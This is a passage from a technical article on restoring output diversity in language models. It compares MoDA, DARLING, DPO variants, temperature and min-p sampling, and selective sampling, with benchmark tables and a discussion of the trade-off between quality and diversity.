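During MoDA training, each role answers the same prompt, and a response's diversity reward depends on its distance from the nearest other response in embedding space. Two identical jokes therefore have a distance of zero, whereas DARLING would still give them partial credit for differing from the rest of the group. A response can receive the diversity reward only if it passes a quality threshold based on five answers from the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length, a change of language and leaked role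 labels.

MoDA produced 40 different shades when asked 100 times for a shade of blue, while the original Qwen3-8B produced about 18. The next table shows results without visible reasoning. Its diversity scores were measured using Sentence-BERT, with the roles switched on.

| Test | Diversity before | Diversity after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
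| HypoBench, hypotheses about datasets | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| PreScience, ideas for future papers | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

HypoBench comes closest to testing the trade-off directly. Its task, proposing hypotheses, was unfamiliar because the training prompts were mostly instructions and open-ended questions. The gain in diversity carried over strongly to this task, but quality fell slightly. On PreScience, diversity barely rose and quality fell again.

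The paper also reports that average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The model answered these without a role, so the increase shows that training preserved its ordinary abilities but doesn't measure the quality of its varied answers. Most of the gain came from three multiple-choice tests, and with visible reasoning the average rose only from 75.8% to 76.8%. In that setting, diversity on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

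Embedding distance can miss both patterns across answers and answers that fit the question poorly. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but these included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which all have "night" in the title, and some of the six are doubtful answers to the question.

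### What sampling can restore

Raising the temperature leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can recover variety from a model that already handles new inputs well. But it recovers only answers that still have a reasonable probability. In the example with answers A, B and C, temperature 2 would raise A from 3% to 15%, while C would still appear only about four times in a million, even if it were a valuable answer that training had suppressed by mistake.

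High temperatures also make unsuitable tokens more likely. If one sensible token has a probability of 99% and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 1% equally, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases the chance of sampling an unsuitable token to 34%. Min-p sampling prevents this by discarding tokens whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

This filter can't recognise a plausible mistake. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, give a word problem about the cost of sports equipment. At one point, the likeliest next token was the correct price, 20. Sampling could instead produce 30, which led to a wrong total. They define the risk of sampling after a partial answer $x$ as

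$$\text{risk}(x) = R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[R([x,v])\big],$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct when the model always chooses the likeliest token from then on, and $v$ is one sampled token. If the likeliest continuation is correct but only 70% of sampled tokens lead to a correct answer, the risk is 0.3.

Their method, selective sampling, uses a small classifier to predict this risk from the model's internal activations. The model picks the most likely token where the predicted risk is high and samples elsewhere. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of mathematics problems, selective sampling balanced accuracy and diversity better than min-p, especially at high temperatures. The two methods differed little at temperatures below about 0.5.

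Troshin and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct n-grams among correct solutions, so the gain may come more from varied wording than from varied solution methods. Their classifier also needs problems with checkable answers, and they trained it on problems from the same tasks they tested. It wouldn't transfer easily to stories, where no single token makes the ending wrong. Changing the prompt, as in verbalized sampling, may recover more diversity there.

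### Comparing the remedies

A direct test would train models with each method on one source, then measure quality and diversity on that source and another. Karouzos and colleagues did this for standard PPO and GRPO with Reddit posts and news articles, but the main results for these remedies don't include such a comparison. DARLING has the strongest evidence for raising quality and diversity together, and MoDA has the most direct evidence that learned variety can carry over to a new task. Figures in different rows aren't comparable because the baselines, models and measures differ.

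| Stage and method | Added cost | Diversity | Quality | Test on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT: GEM | Almost none | Entropy 0.76, against 0.42 for cross-entropy | Equal on one attempt, better over many | Forgetting only: 0.3 points lost, against 1.5 |
| SFT: several data sources | Collecting or generating more data | Higher if the sources disagree | Depends on the sources | Hard to separate from wider coverage |
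| Preferences: forward-KL DPO | None beyond DPO | Distinct-2 of 0.210, against 0.151 for DPO | Accuracy 54.3%, against 67.2% | None in the main diversity comparison |
| Preferences: soft preference learning | One more weight to tune | Higher than DPO | Better than DPO at high temperature | A different benchmark, but no gap |
| Preferences: DivPO | Sampling and scoring a pool per prompt | 15% more distinct words in stories than DPO | Reward 2% lower | None in the original tasks |
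| Reinforcement learning: DARLING | Comparing responses within each group | 5.49 distinct answers, against 2.28 for the better GRPO | AlpacaEval 55.2%, against 52.6% | Different benchmarks, but no gap |
| Reinforcement learning: MoDA | Reference answers, a reward model and six roles | 0.547 on HypoBench, against 0.144 before training | 3.80, against 4.03 | A new task, but no gap |
| Sampling: higher temperature | None | Higher, within what the model retains | Falls, often sharply above 1 | Not a change to the model |
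| Sampling: selective sampling | A small classifier and labelled risks | More varied correct solutions than min-p at equal accuracy | Protected at risky tokens | Classifier trained on the tested tasks |
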